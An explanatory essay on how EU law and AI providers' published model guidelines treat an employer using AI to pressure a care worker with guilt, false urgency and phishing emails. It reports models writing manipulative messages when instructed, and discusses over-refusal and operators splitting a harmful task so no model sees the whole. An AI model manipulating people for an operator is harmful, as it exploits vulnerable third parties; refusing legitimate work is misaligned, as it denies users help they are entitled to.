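Lawmakers were willing to ban emotion recognition in the workplace without a harm threshold. They justified the ban partly by the imbalance of power between employers and staff. The same imbalance makes it hard for Ruth to refuse a shift, but a text that uses guilt to pressure her is banned only if it meets the full harm test. That test does not apply to the ban on software that detects guilt in her voice.

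Defenders of the significant-harm threshold can reply that Article 5 is only a backstop. Even when it doesn't apply, the use of an AI system can be unlawful under other EU law, and the Commission notes that consumer law bans misleading and aggressive practices without requiring significant harm. This is a fair defence of the threshold for customers, but whether it works for employees depends on which of those other laws cover them.

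### Consumer law mostly stops at the workplace

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession, from unfair practices connected with selling or supplying them a product. When the company offers Ruth a Sunday shift, she is selling her labour, so the Directive doesn't cover the claim "Only two places left", though it would probably prohibit the same lie on a hotel-booking site. It doesn't cover the bonus email either, because the email sells nothing. The European Commission points out that Article 5 of the AI Act also protects people outside commercial settings, whereas consumer law protects only consumers. Ruth therefore has to rely on Article 5, under which she must prove greater harm than a consumer would under the Directive.

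An employee can be a consumer when dealing with her own employer. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that a worker at the French energy company EDF was a consumer under the EU's rules on unfair contract terms when he took a home loan from the company through a staff scheme. By analogy, Ruth might be a consumer when she decides about her pension, particularly if a commercial pension firm runs the scheme and the reminders promote its product. The argument is weaker if the pension is simply part of her pay.

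The Digital Services Act bans dark patterns only in the interfaces of online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, so the ban doesn't cover an employer's text messages.

### Undue pressure on platform workers

The Platform Work Directive contains the EU rule that best describes what happens to Ruth, but the rule doesn't apply to her. It bars digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems in a way that puts undue pressure on platform workers or otherwise endangers their safety or their physical or mental health. A breach doesn't require deception or significant harm. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

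Uber used to send earnings prompts to drivers who tried to log off, and these are an obvious test of the rule. One prompt is mild, but a stream of them to someone who has been driving for eleven hours looks like undue pressure. The rule protects drivers who are employees or whom the law presumes to be employees, but not those who are genuinely self-employed. The directive also forbids platforms to process data about the emotional or psychological state of anyone who works through them. This ban is broader than the AI Act's because it isn't limited to faces, voices and other biometric data.

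A digital labour platform provides its service at least partly online, through a website or an app, and organises the work of individuals at a customer's request. A care home isn't one because it looks after people in person, but an app that supplies temporary carers to care homes probably is. The agency worker who covers the shift Ruth refuses may therefore have a legal right, which Ruth lacks, not to be put under undue pressure.

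### What an employer has to tell its staff

Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor and evaluate staff. The shift system probably counts as high-risk if it uses Ruth's past replies to decide which shifts to offer her. If it only chooses the wording of the offers, the company could argue that a manager allocates the work.

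Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed this duty, along with most of the other rules for such systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so the argument doesn't need to be settled yet. Some national laws already give staff more say. In Germany, a company with a works council can't introduce software capable of monitoring employees' behaviour without the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board.

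Other transparency rules have been in force since August 2026. Chatbots and other interactive AI systems must tell people that they are dealing with AI, so an agent that phones Ruth and answers her objections has to do this. A one-way text that the system drafts and the company sends probably doesn't need a visible notice. These rules don't require the company to tell Ruth that it chose the message because guilt has worked on her before.

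### Data protection is the best remedy available

The General Data Protection Regulation protects Ruth more, because it applies to employees and doesn't require significant harm. An employer must use personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and may not reuse it for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Ruth gave her children's details for her parental leave. Using them to make her anxious about old age, or to write a phishing email that she will believe, serves a very different purpose.

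Ruth's record of past replies is a closer case. The company needs to know who accepted which shift to run the rota and pay people, but it doesn't need to work out which emotional appeal each carer finds hardest to refuse. Consent is a weak legal basis at work, so the company would probably claim a legitimate interest in filling shifts. It would then have to weigh that interest against Ruth's, and she could object. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidance on fairness, organisations should also not exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities.

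This protection is limited because it regulates the use of data more than the content of messages. It does little about a lie the company sends to everyone in the same words. A false "Only two places left" sent to all staff would be hard to challenge on these grounds, and so would a standard phishing test whose results the company keeps only briefly and doesn't use against anyone. People can also disagree about whether a particular use of data was fair, and Ruth may not want to argue about it with the people who set her hours.

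She can at least find out what the company has been doing, because she has a right to a copy of her personal data, normally within a month of asking. The copy should include the messages the system sent her, her replies and anything the system inferred from them. If it shows that the system had marked her as responsive to guilt, she could complain to the data-protection authority without having to prove that the lost Sundays made her ill.

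## What should an AI system do when asked to influence a third party?

Ruth can complain to a regulator only after the messages have reached her. The AI system could act earlier, when a manager types a request or gives it a goal. It could write what the manager wants, suggest something more honest, ask a question or decline. What it does depends largely on how its provider trained it, and some providers now publish how they want their models to behave.

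### Drafting a message and sending one

The manager who approves the pension reminders can correct a draft or throw it away, and he may have information about the staff that the system lacks. Nobody checks the shift offers before the system sends them.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. It generally treats causing harm directly as worse than helping someone who then freely chooses to cause it. For example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches lockpicking to a future burglar. By that standard, a system that texts Ruth itself should be more careful than one that drafts texts for a manager to send.

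They also hold Claude to a higher standard when it acts on its own judgement than when it follows instructions. A manager who asks for a shift offer that makes carers feel guilty takes on much of the responsibility for it. If he asks only for a way to get more carers to accept shifts, the system chooses the method and has less excuse for using guilt.

A system that sends messages also tends to have more information than one that only drafts them. A model that drafts one text to Ruth about Sunday can't check whether it will be her fifteenth this month, but an agent with the message log can. The difference between drafting and sending is smaller in practice when a manager approves 600 reminders in an afternoon, because he probably reads only the first few.

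Ruth's status can change too. Anthropic defines users by their role in a conversation, so if an agent built on Claude phones Ruth and she answers, she is arguably a user. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should then never deny being an AI if she sincerely asks, and never use false urgency or exploit her emotions against her interests. If the agent sends her a one-way text instead, she is only a third party and can't rely on those guarantees. It is hard to see why she should have less protection when she can't ask questions.

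The company might compare Ruth to the other side in a negotiation, someone Claude talks to but doesn't act for. Even then, Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate towards her, though it needn't represent her interests.

### Why a rule against lying is not enough

Suppose a provider trains its model never to lie. The rota manager asks it for a text saying "Only two places left for Sunday", and mentions that nine shifts are open. If the model writes the text, it hasn't lied to the manager, because he knows the sentence is false, but he lies to Ruth when he sends it.

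Anthropic's honesty rules have the same limit. Under them, Claude should basically never lie to anyone it interacts with, but they cover only sincere assertions, meaning claims Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. Claude therefore isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay on request or plays a character. Whether it may help someone else deceive depends on Anthropic's principles about harm and on Claude's broader values. Writing a report on manipulation tactics may be fine, but helping someone manipulate another person into self-harm is not.

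If a provider banned its model from writing anything that might deceive somebody who took it as true, the model couldn't write dialogue for a fictional liar or show staff what a phishing email looks like. A rule that covers only harm is too narrow. Like Article 5, it would let the model write the misleading €40 line. Anthropic partly avoids this gap because it doesn't want Claude to produce either deceptive or harmful texts, though Claude still has to weigh benefits and drawbacks.

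When the system sends the message itself, it can't treat the words as somebody else's. Anthropic's exemption applies only when both sides know that a statement isn't sincere, and Ruth doesn't know. The system also writes the message, so the company couldn't fairly compare it to a postman who merely delivers letters.

"Your team will be short on Sunday" is true, so a ban on false statements wouldn't cover it. Anthropic's stricter standards for Claude's own conduct also rule out misleading people through selective emphasis, and allow appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. A system that followed these standards when texting Ruth would have to mention the agency worker.

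### What providers say about people outside the conversation

Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. They give users a list of guarantees, but for third parties they have Claude weigh how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. Claude should give operators the benefit of the doubt when an instruction would make sense for a legitimate business, but less as the potential harm grows. Filling Sunday shifts is plainly legitimate, so Claude would probably write a warm text about short-handed colleagues if a manager asked for one.

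OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. It organised the new version around five values. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Those affected presumably include people who receive a message. Another value is strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves. If "people" includes Ruth, a text that exploits her guilt conflicts with this value, but OpenAI may mainly have users in mind.

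OpenAI (2025) made its firmest commitment before the update, in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, where it promised not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reports that such red lines are unchanged. A system that sends each of 2,000 carers the appeal they find hardest to refuse is both targeted and scaled, but whether it manipulates them depends on how manipulation is defined. The promise is therefore clearest in cases where people already agree on what counts as manipulation.

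Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the update's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also reports a new rule that a model should not get round a prohibition by delegating, so a model that may not manipulate Ruth may not ask another model to do it. The updated list of risks includes "third-party manipulation", but this seems to refer to outsiders who give the model harmful instructions, not to people like Ruth.

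In the 2025 version, OpenAI left spam and scams mainly to its usage policies and to enforcement outside the model, because the harm depends on how people use the text. This approach suits the shift offers because a single offer looks harmless, and only the account's records would show that the company sends thousands of them.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its plan for managing severe risks from its models. The addition covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour so effectively that misuse would cause harm on a severe scale. That gives Google a reason to test a model's abilities before release, but it isn't guidance on how the model should answer a request for one text message. Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, use a broader standard in their research, holding that manipulation always does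 "process harm" because it undermines a person's reasoning, even if it fails or leaves her no worse off. By that standard, the €40 line harms Ruth even though she gains a pension.

These documents describe what providers aim for. Anthropic admits that Claude might not always live up to its constitution. OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

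### Do models refuse?

The available tests suggest that models often comply. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics when Akbulut and colleagues told it to, and Heiding and colleagues' phishing experiment depended on models writing the emails when asked.

PersuSafety, a 2025 test by Liu and colleagues, measures refusal more directly. It gives models unethical persuasion tasks and records whether they refuse, and whether outside pressure changes their behaviour. Liu and colleagues found safety problems in most of the eight models, including failures to recognise harmful tasks. Those models are now old, so the result is a poor guide to current refusal rates.

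A test that only counts refusals would give full marks to a model that refused everything. A more useful test for workplace messages would give the model pairs of requests that differ in one fact. In one version of the pension request, Friday could be the last chance to join, and in the other, a monthly cut-off. The model should write "last chance" in the first case and object to it in the second.

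### Is the AI complicit?

The main argument for declining is that helping someone do wrong is itself wrong. If a manager wrongs Ruth by sending her a lie, a copywriter who knowingly wrote it for him shares the blame. The argument holds even if an AI model isn't a moral agent, because its provider can still be blameworthy for deciding what the model would help with and charging for that help.

Providers can reply that the operator is responsible. Businesses that build on Claude must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and in doing so take on responsibility for using it appropriately. This is a good reason to blame the care company most, but others may still share the blame. Anthropic gives the example of a financial adviser who makes bad investments because a client told him to. He is less culpable than one who does so unprompted, but he may still have acted wrongly.

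A stronger version of the reply is that a model that refused to write anything it considered manipulative would impose one disputed theory of manipulation on everyone who used it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants models to follow a chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. A model should therefore refuse mainly when the influence would be wrong on nearly every account, as with a lie told to staff for the company's gain. When the accounts differ, as they do about a single true text that makes people feel guilty, the model should normally explain its concern and offer an alternative, but leave the decision to the manager.

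Another reply, that persuasion is an ordinary part of business, justifies one-sided advertisements but not false statements in them. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that OpenAI lets users and developers explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint. Models can therefore write one-sided advertisements, and it would be absurd to forbid this.

The model is less complicit in a single text such as "Your team will be short on Sunday", because any manager could write it without help. The company has a much weaker excuse when it depends on AI for scale and tailoring, because no manager could write a different text for each of 2,000 carers and match it to their past replies.

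The hardest objection to answer is that a model can't verify what people tell it. A request for a phishing email may come from a security team or from a criminal posing as one. Askell and colleagues point out that someone who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the result. They also suggest imagining that 1,000 different people sent the same request, then choosing the one response that would be best across the whole group.

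Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 work in security and 50 are criminals. There are then 19 security workers for every criminal, so helping them all does more good than harm if the average extra harm from helping a criminal is less than 19 times the average benefit of helping a security worker. For a generic email about a parcel, the extra harm is small because criminals already have plenty of those. For an email to a named woman that mentions her children, the extra harm is much larger, but the benefit probably isn't, since a company can test its staff without such details. A model won't have the real proportions, but it can still identify the second request as riskier.

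The software around a model can check things that the model can't. For example, a security-training firm can make customers prove that they control an email domain, and send tests only to addresses on that domain. In the shift case, if the system has access to the rota, it can check that nine shifts are open instead of relying on someone's word.

### What refusing costs

Askell and colleagues insist that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. In security training, the harm done by refusing depends on what the model refuses. If it won't write any simulated phishing emails, a company may lose the small extra protection that a fake email seemed to give in the Dutch experiment. If it refuses only to write emails promising a false bonus, the company loses very little, because it can test staff with a dull email about an account update. If it also refused to explain how bonus scams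 work, staff would be less safe and no one would be spared a deception.

A model that is too suspicious of emotion can do harm in health campaigns. Suppose a health service asks for a letter to 100,000 people who are overdue for cancer screening. If the letter works as well as the average nudge in DellaVigna and Linos's trials, it will bring in about 1,400 more people than sending nothing. A model that treated any mention of death or family as manipulation might refuse to write it, or might leave out the facts that make screening worthwhile. Fear is a reasonable response to cancer, so the letter can mention the risk as long as it does so accurately. The model should object if the health service wants to claim falsely that these are the last appointments of the year.

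An AI system can object to one sentence of a message and still write the rest. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for a flatmate advertisement that excludes white people. The recommended response is to write the advertisement without the exclusion and tell the user so, because otherwise the model deceives the person it is working for. Anthropic likewise doesn't want Claude to deliberately do weaker work while implying that it is the best it can do.

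### The three cases as requests

| Request | Best response | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pension reminder with accurate terms | Help | It is true and staff gain |
| "Join by Friday", with no other details | Ask whether people can join later | The answer changes the wording |
| The same line, leaving out that they can | Offer an honest version | It would mislead staff |
| A text to all available carers about a real gap tonight | Help | It is true, and residents need someone |
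| Shift offers that raise acceptances by any means | Help within limits, and state them | The company gains and carers lose |
| Guilt aimed at those who give in most easily | Decline | It exploits a weakness, on a large scale |
| A fake account update to test staff | Help, and draft the explanation for afterwards | The lie is minor and brief |
| The false €500 bonus | Decline, and offer an announced drill | Staff need the money |

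Asking the manager about the deadline is different from asking whether he means well, because the deadline is a fact that belongs in the message. The 2025 Model Spec told models never to ask about someone's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. This is sensible, since the question may offend an honest person and a dishonest one will give the right answer anyway.

In the pension case, the manager also gave the system everyone's family circumstances. The system should help him without using those details, and explain that it left out the question about Ruth's children because it doesn't know whether she would need their support. If he has checked that the state pension wouldn't cover her basic needs, he can tell the system, which could then add a general sentence about that gap to everyone's reminder without mentioning anyone's children.

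The shift request is the most difficult because nothing in it is objectionable. The system should accept the job but tell the managers that it will send plain daytime offers that mention the agency worker, and that it won't use past replies to choose an emotional appeal. The managers may object that fewer carers will accept. If they then tell it to use whatever works on each carer, it should decline, because they would be asking it to benefit the company by exploiting low-paid people who depend on them.

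This is harder to arrange when the operator divides the work. A language model might only be asked for ten friendly ways to mention a staff shortage, while a separate bandit algorithm decides who gets which one. The model would have no reason to refuse, and the bandit can't recognise guilt. Askell and colleagues hope that Claude, by thinking about its responses as general policies, can resist attempts to split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. But the operator may have split the task for technical reasons, and the model may never see the other part. Then only the operator, or a provider that monitors the whole account, can notice the problem.

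The security team behind the bonus email has a good purpose and may be unhappy with a refusal. The model should say that it won't promise money to staff who need it, and offer to write an account-update email or an announced drill instead. It could reasonably help the team run a small, anonymous test to measure how many people fall for the bonus email, if the team promises to tell everyone the truth within hours.

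A model that only writes the email can't make sure the team does this. An agent that runs the test can schedule the explanation before it sends the first email, and cancel the test if someone deletes the explanation.
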